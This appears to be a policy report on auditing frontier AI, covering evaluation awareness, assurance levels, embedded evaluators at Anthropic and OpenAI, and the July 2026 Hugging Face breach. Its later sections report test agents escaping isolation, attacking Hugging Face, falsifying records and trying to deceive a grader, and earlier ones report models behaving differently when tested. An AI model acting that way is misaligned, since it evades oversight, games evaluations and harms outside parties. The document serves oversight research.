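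These results weaken the case for always demanding white-box access, but they don't settle the dispute. The agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model by current standards, and a better investigator might learn more from the same clues. The planted behaviours may also differ from faults that arise by accident. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) shows that the way researchers plant a behaviour affects how well the tools work. Across 19 models with planted behaviours, one white-box tool worked better on models that had kept more of their original general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76).

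The type of black-box access the banks' auditor gets could matter as much as whether its access is black-box or white-box. A's ordinary endpoint may not let customers remove the chat format or write the start of a reply. The auditor could ask to be able to do both without seeing any of the model's internals.

### Models that recognise a test

Black-box testing also assumes that a model behaves the same way for an auditor as for customers. A model that can recognise when it is being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness, might behave better during the audit than afterwards. Anthropic's staff saw something similar when Mythos Preview wrote notes to a reviewer whom nobody had mentioned.

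*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 37 open models could tell test conversations from real use. Of these, 24 did better than chance, and the best scored an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.82 for people. Much of this skill was recognising the typical format of a test. When the researchers varied format independently of purpose, the best score fell to 0.62 and several models dropped to about chance.

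They then tested whether such cues changed behaviour. Across 35 models, average compliance with harmful requests was 18.0%. It fell to 13.2% when the prompt mentioned that a grader would assess the answer. An auditor would worry about that drop, but compliance fell further, to 12.2%, when the prompt described the situation as real. In a separate experiment with one small model, describing a task as hypothetical reduced outright refusals from 16.5% to 10.7%, mostly because the model gave vague answers instead.

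Nayan and colleagues' results support the claim that signs of a test can shift a model's score in either direction, which is weaker than their conclusion that test scores make models look safer than they are. The models were small, with at most 32 billion parameters, so the study provides little evidence about how well the leading models recognise tests. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) recommends that evaluators record how a model interprets a test, because different interpretations can affect its behaviour differently and a single rate of awareness would not show this.

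A model can behave differently in a test without any intention to deceive. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) considers a model whose behaviour depends on some feature of the input that is rare in tests but common in real use, such as abusive language. As with Anthropic's rarest training errors, a small sample would probably miss it. If the feature appears in one test question in a thousand, 500 independent questions have a 39% chance of including it, and the auditor would need about 3,000 to reach 95%. The auditor would need fewer questions if they resembled real use. D could provide a sample of real customers' messages, with personal details removed. These would also contain fewer signs of a test.

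Access to a model's internals gives an auditor another check. Nayan and colleagues trained probes on the activations of some of the models. After rewording, the models' own answers distinguished test prompts from others no better than chance, but the probes still separated them almost perfectly (AUROC above 0.98). The researchers could also change the models' behaviour by altering the relevant activations. An auditor could do the same to test whether a model behaves worse when it no longer detects signs of a test.

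### The four AI Assurance Levels

A reader of an audit report needs to know how much confidence the auditor's access justifies. In January 2026, Miles Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) in *Frontier AI Auditing*. At each level, the auditor has more access than at the one before and relies less on the company's word. The costs given for the levels are rough estimates.

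| Level | Duration and cost | What the auditor can examine | What it can conclude | What it can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Several versions of the model through an API, with its written reasoning and output scores; safety filters on or off; some internal documents | Standard tests did or did not find a dangerous ability or an obvious failure of a safeguard | Abilities that take skill to bring out; practices that differ from the documents; any deliberate concealment |
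| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some of the model's internals; samples of logs and training data; decision records; staff in several departments | The company did run its tests as described and followed its release rules in the areas examined | Problems in areas outside the sample; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models' weights, the training data and any relevant decision or system, with continuous monitoring | The company has no large undisclosed training runs and has not seriously misrepresented its work | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself |
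| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | The computing hardware and tamper-evident logs, with unannounced inspections by several teams | The company is keeping to agreed limits, even if it is trying to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion |

*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for all leading developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. It forecasts that AAL-2 will become practical during 2026, but describes AAL-4 as infeasible at the time of writing.

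The levels help with claims about a whole company, where an auditor must consider whether the company is hiding something. They suit narrow questions less well, because each higher level increases duration, access and cost together. If the banks wanted to know only whether A's model treats two groups of customers equally, Goyal and colleagues' results suggest that they should spend the money on queries. The levels also apply only to the developer, so none covers D's finished assistant.

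### Matching the access to the question

The auditor can therefore begin with the banks' questions and ask A, C or D for the least access needed to answer each one. The table combines Casper and colleagues' list of techniques with the experiments and the AALs. The entries on manipulation and lies are the least certain because they depend on one set of experiments.

| Question | Least access that can answer it | What else the auditor needs |
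|---|---|---|
| Does the assistant give the right deadline for disputing a payment? | Black-box access to D's finished assistant | The correct deadline, and questions like those customers ask |
| Does it treat two groups of customers differently? | Black-box access to D's finished assistant | About 1,920 queries per group for a margin of 3 points |
| Did the model or a filter cause a bad answer? | Black-box access to the model with C's filters switched off | The same prompt, documents and settings |
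| Does the model have a hidden objective? | No reliable minimum; black-box access that allows raw text and prefilled replies is a reasonable start | Training data if possible, and time to follow up clues |
| Did the company report the model's real answer? | Grey-box access to raw scores, and preferably hidden layers | About 100 queries per model, and a probe trained on similar models |
| Is the model lying in a way that researchers have already studied? | Activations from one hidden layer | Labelled examples of that kind of lie |
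| Could further training bring back a dangerous ability? | Permission to fine-tune the model, which can stay on A's servers | Suitable training examples and computing power |
| Did A train the model on harmful or biased data? | The training data | A's records of where the data came from |
| Did A follow its own rules before release? | Internal records and interviews, as in AAL-2 | Freedom to choose which decisions to examine |
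| Is A hiding a large training run? | Continuous records of computing use, as in AAL-3 | Evidence that the records are complete |

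## Placing outside evaluators inside the developer

An auditor who wants to know whether a developer followed its own rules before a release needs internal records and interviews. Until recently, outside evaluators seldom got either. Developers usually gave them API access to a nearly finished model, and the evaluators reported what it could do.

In 2026 a few outside evaluators began working in developers' offices. Charnock, Williams and colleagues call this an embedded assessment in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026). They want the evaluators to have the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments. Inspectors also work on site in banking and meat production.

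### Why testing a finished model was not enough

Apollo Research is a lab that studies whether AI models covertly work against their developers. Its paper *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why tests of a model's final version miss important risks.

One reason to place outside evaluators inside the developer is that developers use their models internally long before releasing them. A misaligned model could interfere with the training of its successor, and a test just before release would come too late to prevent that. Apollo argues that such a test would also have come too late to prevent the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, because the behaviour behind it arose much earlier in development.

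Many risks also depend on a company's procedures and controls as much as on the model. Apollo takes this point from METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026 after an exercise with four companies in February and March. The last reason is evaluation awareness, which is less of a problem with logs of a model's everyday work inside the company because they record what it did outside formal tests.

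An embedded evaluator can answer some questions that a tester of the finished model cannot. Suppose a developer's model sometimes cheats at its tasks. An outside tester may observe the cheating, but needs the training records to find out whether the developer's scoring system rewarded it. The tester also has no way to learn what the developer's own agents may do on its computers, since customers never use those agents.

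Monitoring is another example. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to check whether a developer's monitors cover the activity that matters, whether they reliably flag harmful behaviour, and whether staff deal with the flags properly. Suppose A's monitors cover 90% of what its agents do and flag 80% of the harmful actions within that part, and staff respond properly to 75% of the flags. The share of harmful actions that get a proper response is

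0.90 × 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.54.

Nearly half of the harmful actions would go without one, although each figure seems respectable. Someone who tested only the monitoring software would learn the 80% figure but not the other two.

METR carried out the first embedded assessment of this kind in March 2026. One staff member spent three weeks trying to get past some of the monitors Anthropic uses on its internal agents, and found several vulnerabilities the company had not known about. The exercise was small, but Anthropic could fix the vulnerabilities before they led to an incident. METR's later six-day investigation at OpenAI began only after the Hugging Face break-in.

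### What the companies promised

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether Anthropic kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess its training processes as well as its finished models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge on 12 September.

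The two companies also made a looser promise under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes this as a pledge to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. A company could keep that promise while showing evaluators much less than an employee can see.

The difference mattered in November, when OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, notes that OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the Accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. He welcomes the programme and thinks OpenAI chose credible partners, but concludes that the programme falls short of what Altman promised.

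### How the agreements compare

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. The clearest terms for embedded evaluators at OpenAI are in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, by the non-profit research lab Transluce.

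| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Six on site; the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people for the assessment published in November | Six | Transluce staff whom OpenAI has approved |
| Duration | Eleven weeks for that assessment; Anthropic has promised ongoing access | Four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Scope | How far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research; reviews of its risk reports | Whether models covertly work against OpenAI, and whether it would notice | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking |
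| Systems open to them | Internal tools; data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and use of AI; the private version of a risk report | Selected models, including unreleased ones; versions saved during training; training data; monitoring records | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only, with their full written reasoning; selected tests; many transcripts |
| Redaction right | Any non-public information | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
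| Publication | METR publishes its conclusions, and may disclose whether they depended on redacted evidence | Two public reports, which may explain how redactions affected the conclusions | A public report, with no results about internal-only models |

Neither METR nor Transluce accepts payment for this work. But developers let METR use their models for free, and OpenAI covers Transluce's computing costs and provides its devices.

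OpenAI's other two agreements are with METR and Goodfire, a company that studies models' internal workings. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's own monitors may have missed. It can question versions of the model saved at different points in the run, and it sets its own priorities within the agreed access. A further assessment of the monitors themselves is only provisionally agreed. Goodfire will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but it plans to publish some.

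Transluce can examine at least one of OpenAI's internal-only models, but it accepted a restriction that keeps the results from the public. The restriction is awkward because evaluators work inside a developer mainly to study what outsiders cannot. The full report will go to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board that has authority over the company. Transluce can also take disputes about access or redactions to that committee.

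Transluce wrote in its announcement that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Some press coverage was less frank about the limits at Anthropic. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, told French readers that the company could not silence METR. Anthropic has no veto over METR's conclusions, but it can remove the evidence for them.

### Who may talk to whom

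Employees often know about problems that no document records. If A's engineers had privately worried about a test for months, an evaluator might find out over lunch or by reading their messages.

OpenAI has restricted outside evaluators' access to its employees and internal messages. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

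Apollo also can't publish what an employee says unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it by other means. The rule has some merit because one employee's remark may be wrong, and readers might take it for the company's position. But it gives OpenAI some control over what evidence its critics can publish. If OpenAI declines to confirm a statement, Apollo can tell readers so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

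OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to more employees.

Charnock and colleagues recommend that an evaluator receive any information it requests unless the developer has a specific reason to refuse, and that the developer disclose that reason to the evaluator. Under its agreement with Transluce, OpenAI instead decides on each request, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI declined.

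### Apollo's complaint about its access

Less than a month after the announcement, Apollo and OpenAI disagreed in public about what Apollo could examine. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote that OpenAI took the whole assessment to cover only "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo". He said OpenAI was disappointed by what he saw as an attempt to influence a decision while discussions continued. Both statements appear in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026).

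Both statements may be accurate. OpenAI had planned Apollo's work in two stages, and Chen was referring to initial access, so he may have expected it to widen later. Meinke was describing OpenAI's interpretation of the whole assessment.

Apollo had set out to assess four claims:

- Training did not give the model a reason to subvert its developers' control.
- Strong tests do not bring out such behaviour.
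- The model has not attempted it during internal use.
- If the model reasoned about it, OpenAI's monitors could detect that reasoning.

An evaluator with access to one part of one model's training could give a partial answer about training, but might overlook a problem in the rest of it and would learn almost nothing about the model's behaviour during internal use. In a memo that Faisal quotes, Nightingale judges that the access was insufficient for the claims Apollo was supposed to assess, and less than OpenAI's announcement had offered.

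EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo had already said the pilot's terms did not meet its standard for a credible embedded evaluation. Talks were still under way in early December. Apollo's eventual reports should therefore state which models and periods it examined for each claim, and readers should treat any claim without that information as untested.

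### What METR found at Anthropic

METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports since 2025, often critically. In May, METR (2026) judged that the company had not adequately supported its conclusion about the risks of automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used AI. METR considered the survey weak evidence because of its sample size and framing, and because people are poor at estimating how much AI speeds up their own work.

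In October METR reviewed the section on misalignment in high-stakes settings in a later Anthropic risk report. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low as of July, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. METR described the report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

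Only an evaluator with access to the private version could have made that last point. A reader with only the public report would have overrated the monitoring and had no way to discover the mistake.

METR next assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's model development. Its staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3.

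The main measurement behind this used Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into a single score. Since October 2025 the score had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, but was very uncertain about this.

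AP (2026) simplified METR's result when it reported that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR had compared the current pace with a nineteen-month average, and only for well-specified tasks, where progress is easier to measure.

On the same day, METR also published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

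*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's estimate. In August the company wrote publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2, and it added that exceeding 2 overall seemed plausible. METR calculated from figures in that version that one of the company's main indicators implied 1.97. Anthropic's public sentence was consistent with its best estimate but did not show how close that estimate was to 2.

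### What a reader can infer when the evidence is withheld

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's November assessment, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The evaluators state that they could freely publish their broadest conclusions about risk, but that the company had removed most of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers.

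A reader can still learn something from a conclusion without its evidence, in the same way that a patient can learn something from a doctor's opinion without seeing the scan. How much depends on how often the evaluator would endorse a false claim. Let *p* be the probability that a reader gave to a claim beforehand, *t* the chance that the evaluator endorses it if it is true, and *f* the chance that the evaluator endorses it if it is false. After an endorsement, the probability becomes

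*pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

Suppose a reader considers a safety claim as likely as not, so *p* is 0.5, and *t* is 0.9. If the evaluator would endorse a false claim 30% of the time, its endorsement raises the probability that the claim is true to 75%. If that rate is 60%, perhaps because the evaluator sees only what the company selects, the endorsement raises the probability to only 60%.

Redaction makes *f* much harder for the reader to estimate, although it does not change *f* itself. If the evidence were available, another expert could check whether the evaluator had overlooked something. The reader instead has to rely on other information, such as the evaluator's access, its skill and how often it has disagreed with the company. METR's record helps because it had publicly told Anthropic in May that a conclusion lacked adequate support.

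Evaluators can also help readers by describing what was redacted. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both METR and Anthropic were uncertain what to make of it. Readers therefore have little reason to assume that the redactions hide a decisive document, and other experts might have reached a different estimate from the same material.

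An evaluator can sometimes say which way withheld evidence points. In October, for example, METR wrote that unpublished examples made Anthropic's monitoring look weaker. Such a statement is more informative than a notice that the company redacted something, and it need not reveal secrets.

An evaluator can also judge whether a company's redactions are justified. METR (2025) compared the private and public versions of an Anthropic report and found the redactions justified on balance. METR (2026) assessed the redactions in a report on Claude Opus 4.6 against four criteria. Readers still have to trust METR, but they no longer have to take the company's word that it had good reasons for the redactions.

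A heavily redacted report can help bank D decide what to ask A for in confidence. D could also ask the evaluator whether the published conclusion covered the version D uses.

### How independent the evaluators are

Developers still carry out most evaluations themselves. A mapping of 519 evaluations in 75 system cards classed 68% as internal. An embedded evaluator adds a second opinion, but the developer invites the evaluator, provides the workspace and can end the arrangement.

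In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic could not withdraw. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Financial auditors with such ties would have to recuse themselves.

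METR has criticised Anthropic, which counts against the idea that these ties make METR timid. Gyges published the critique in September, before the October and November reviews. The argument about authority, however, does not depend on METR being timid. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank cannot ask its supervisor to leave. Even if METR publishes an unwelcome conclusion, it cannot order Anthropic to act on it.

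Payment can also compromise an evaluator's independence. METR and Transluce refuse it, so they don't depend on a developer's fees, although they still need its permission to work. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially. Goodfire's independence is harder to judge. Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused. He takes the refusal as a sign of good motives, but thinks the assessment looks much like contract work. The assessment may help OpenAI make its models safer, but Goodfire's findings should carry less weight as outside confirmation.

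An evaluator's independence also depends on employees' willingness to talk. OpenAI's dismissal of researchers accused of sharing information with METR led to a dispute. Whatever the merits of that case, staff who think they could be fired for talking to an evaluator will probably say less. A clear rule about what they may disclose, and to whom, would protect both them and the company's secrets.

To address evaluators' weak authority, Charnock and colleagues propose a way to escalate unresolved concerns. They want a senior employee to be formally responsible for the company's response, serious disagreements to go to its board or another oversight body, and the worst cases to eventually go to a government. They also want the company to publish which recommendations it will adopt and report its progress. Law could make the arrangement harder to withdraw. They cite SB 315, an Illinois law that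 requires annual third-party audits of large developers' compliance with some of its requirements, though the developers hire the auditors themselves.

### Why access alone is not evidence

An evaluator who works inside the developer and can open every file can still miss problems. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators have too few resources or developers ignore their findings. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, has likewise said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

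The amount of material is one obstacle. After its own incidents, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts. Six evaluators each reading 200 transcripts a day for 30 working days would read 36,000, or less than 0.01% of such a collection. If ten transcripts recorded a serious incident and the evaluators chose at random, they would have about a 1 in 1,300 chance of seeing even one of the ten. They therefore have to search for suspicious cases with software, often another AI model, and the reliability of their report depends on that search. Readers need to know how the evaluators tested the search, for instance by planting known incidents and counting how many it found.

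OpenAI warns that claims about a model's abilities are only as strong as the elicitation behind them. This applies to an embedded evaluator's tests as much as to those in a system card.

Evaluators may not have time to follow up on what they find. Transluce has six weeks, so an unexpected result in the fifth would leave little time to explain it. Charnock and colleagues regard occasional visits as an interim measure. They recommend continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every quarter, so that evaluators can return to a problem and check whether the developer's fix worked.

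### The companies' case for limits

Anthropic argues that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as details of its computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. This is a better argument for redacting public documents than for restricting what evaluators see, because METR's staff can read a document in Anthropic's offices without it being published, which is largely the purpose of bringing them inside.

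Access does carry risks. Evaluators on site may see secrets unrelated to their work, and some may later join a competitor. Charnock and colleagues accept this and suggest vetting, supervision, limits on what evaluators can take away, and a cooling-off period before they work for a competitor. Companies may also fear that an evaluator will find misconduct that exposes them to lawsuits. They can reasonably want agreed procedures for handling such findings, but fear of lawsuits is a poor reason to keep an evaluator away from the evidence.

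Someone who fears fast AI development could support the November redactions on safety grounds, because if Anthropic had found a way for AI to double the speed of its research, a detailed account could help its competitors do the same. But the secrecy also benefits Anthropic commercially, and a reader cannot tell which motive was behind it. An independent party that approved each redaction could judge this, which is why Charnock and colleagues want the right to redact to be narrowly defined and never to cover findings merely because they are unfavourable.

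OpenAI's principles, as described in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), also include giving the company time to fix a problem before an evaluator publishes it. Security researchers often agree to such delays because publishing an unfixed weakness helps attackers. But the delay should have a deadline. If an evaluator found that a fault in A's model had already reached customers, every week of delay would keep C and D exposed, when they could switch off the affected feature if they knew about the fault.

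### What embedded evaluators cannot see of downstream products

OpenAI's first assessments focus on models during training and internal use, and Charnock and colleagues limit their main recommendations to a developer's internal use of AI. Both choices are reasonable because internal models can cause serious harm before any customer uses them. But as a result, an embedded evaluator may spend months inside A without examining any product built on A's model.

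Even a broader agreement with A would not give the evaluator access to C's or D's records, which A's own auditors cannot see either. The evaluator could learn which version A sold, what A knew about its weaknesses and whether A had promised to notify customers of changes. But if the assistant gave the wrong deadline for disputing a payment, A's logs might not show the error.

An evaluator inside A could still check how information from customers reaches the people who can act on it. It could choose twenty complaints from companies such as C, find out who read each one and when, and see whether any led to a new test. If C had not passed on D's complaint, the sample would not include it, so the evaluator would also have to ask C how many complaints it had received but never passed on.

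## Investigating an incident from outside: the July 2026 Hugging Face breach

An embedded evaluator can look for faults before they affect anyone outside the developer, but an investigator who arrives after an incident has to work out what happened, often from records that several companies hold separately. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is a well-documented example.

OpenAI was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. It intended the agents to work separately and without internet access, but they contacted each other, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face had no part in the tests and could not observe them.

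### What each company knew and when

Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August. Others come from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and OpenAI's accompanying summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event | Who knew at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training leaves the first note for other agents on an improvised message board | Apparently nobody |
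| Late May | Agents reach the internet without permission | One team at OpenAI |
| 27 June | A security monitor raises an alert about agents in a test | OpenAI's on-call staff, who advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI finds that agents have taken over an internal software store | OpenAI's security staff, who make repairs; tests resume on 7 July |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again | Apparently nobody |
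| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which detects them and shuts them out | Hugging Face, which does not know whose agents they are |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the breach, which it has also reported to law enforcement | The public, but not who was responsible |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the breach affected its data | OpenAI does not yet suspect its own agents |
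| 19 July | A monitor detects unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems, and staff begin stopping the tests | OpenAI, which sees no link to Hugging Face |
| 20 July | The companies compare evidence and find the link | Both companies |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role | The public |
| 26 August | OpenAI and the outside investigators publish separate reports | The public |

OpenAI therefore had warnings roughly six weeks, two weeks and six days before the break-in began. Staff had seen the agents' message board in May and again in June, but the information did not pass between teams, and according to OpenAI the leaders who handled the July outage were unaware of the board. In its technical report, OpenAI writes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In the summary it published the same day, it writes that they "should have", which comes closer to admitting a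 failure.

Each company held part of the evidence about who was responsible. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them in response to the breach, and had also found the name of an OpenAI server during its investigation. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reconstructs this exchange from a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference in August.

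Hugging Face's own monitoring shortened the attack considerably. The agents had access to its servers for between two and three days. If Hugging Face had depended on OpenAI to notice the attack and report it, the agents could have kept that access for at least nine days. They might have done less in the extra week, though, because many of them, including those coordinating the attack, had stopped running early on 12 July.

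It is less clear when AI regulators found out. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who was responsible for the AI Act in the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company's blog post. He presumably meant OpenAI's post of 21 July. OpenAI's list of key events, which ends on 20 July, includes no notice to a regulator.

### What each account establishes

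Hugging Face's statements are the best evidence about what the breach meant for its users. On 16 July it reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. It said it had found no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets that other companies download. Suppose vendor C had downloaded the embedding model for the bank's assistant from Hugging Face. C would most have needed to know whether the model had been tampered with, and could have checked by comparing the file's hash with one recorded before the breach.

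Dubach points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the absence of an unauthorised release does not mean that nobody had the access to make one. According to OpenAI's report, agents did modify a private Hugging Face code repository, although the change never reached a released product. They also ran commands on 41 of the company's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

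Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions but initially did not know which model had carried them out. It first tried to analyse the log with commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack code. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open model, on its own computers. In late July it published a 23-page technical account, to which OpenAI contributed, as Fortune (2026) reported.

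OpenAI's report is the main source on what the company's staff saw and did, and the fullest account of the training runs in May and the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems. The security company CrowdStrike helped check the key findings, but as an adviser to OpenAI's lawyers.

The outside investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety group Redwood Research. They concentrated on the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they estimate that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. An internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release powered about 95% of the agents involved. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to customers.

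The investigators' most important correction was to OpenAI's account of why the agents attacked Hugging Face. In July OpenAI (2026) wrote that the models had broken in to obtain test solutions. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents could already produce the answers and attacked mainly to learn how the scoring worked, because they wrongly believed that the scoring would reject answers they had got by cheating. In its technical report OpenAI still describes an attempt to steal solutions, but it acknowledges in the summary that many agents carried on after they had found the answer.

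This difference affects what OpenAI would need to fix. Better protection for the test answers would do little to stop agents that already have them, so the company would also have to address whatever makes its models try to deceive a scoring system.

Both reports also list impossible tasks as a cause, but their figures differ. Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate by ExploitGym's creators that 30–40% of the target programs cannot be hacked in the intended way. OpenAI reports that its models had never produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from this group. Both figures could be right, because OpenAI's scoring checked only the answer, so a model could get credit for a task with no legitimate solution.

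### How the outside investigators worked

On 29 July OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions:

- Which models took part?
- What instructions did they have?
- What did they do, and in what order?
- How did they reason?
- Did they try to conceal their actions?
- Did they work together?
- Did the test itself contribute to the behaviour?

OpenAI asked for the question about the test. The others resemble questions that METR had already proposed for investigations of this kind.

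The original plan allowed two days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI first supplied about 80 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning, and then about 200 more. The investigators didn't know how much of the attack these covered. To check, they picked messages at random from the message board and searched the transcripts for the agents that had written them. If the set were complete, they would find nearly all of these agents.

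They traced only three of 15 messages about the attack to their authors. OpenAI repeated the check on about 300 such messages and traced a quarter. After allowing for authors that the search had missed, it estimated the transcripts' coverage at roughly 30%. A report that relied on those transcripts could have missed most of what happened.

OpenAI invited the investigators back twice, which brought their time on site to six days. On the last visit it gave them about 1,200 more transcripts, bringing the total to about 1,300. It had selected the new ones with a simple search for agents that used the message board. This time the investigators traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact point where an agent had written them, and another six to an agent in the set. Because they checked only 100 messages, the true share written by agents in the set could be as low as about 95%. Many transcripts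 also had gaps, so the investigators estimated that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board. The check could not detect agents that had taken part without using the message board, although other searches suggested that little communication had happened elsewhere.

The larger set changed their findings as well as their confidence. They learned only on the last visit that some transcripts contained falsified records.

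Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, too much for three people to read, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the analysis, using about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI, and spot-checked its work. They ran into the same kind of safety filters that Hugging Face had run into, but OpenAI could switch them off. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

### Which conclusions the limits weaken

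| Limit | What it weakens |
|---|---|
| OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July, and the investigators saw only one transcript from before 6 July | Any conclusion about when the behaviour began or ended; agents were still attacking OpenAI's own systems on 19 July |
| The seven questions left out training and other incidents | Any claim that this was an isolated event, or about how the behaviour arose |
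| Six days on site | Findings on how well the agents organised themselves and how often they tried to get round security checks, since the investigators had little time to read their search results on either |
| Gaps in the transcripts | Counts of rare behaviour, and any claim that something never happened |
| GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the analysis | Judgements about the agents' motives and how deceptive they were |
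| The investigators could not query the main model | Explanations of what caused the behaviour |
| The investigators had no direct access to OpenAI's systems | Assurance that the transcripts were unaltered and that nothing important happened between 26 June and 6 July, both of which rest on OpenAI's word |
| OpenAI could remove any non-public information | What readers can learn about the size of the tests and the training of the main model |

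The use of GPT-5.6 Sol is a particular concern because copies of the same model had taken part in the attack. The investigators found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case it described a deceptive act without making clear that it was deceptive. A second copy then suggested that the first had exaggerated how worrying the behaviour was. The investigators did not catch the model lying, but weren't confident they would have noticed. Repeating part of the work with another developer's model could have given them more confidence in its judgements.

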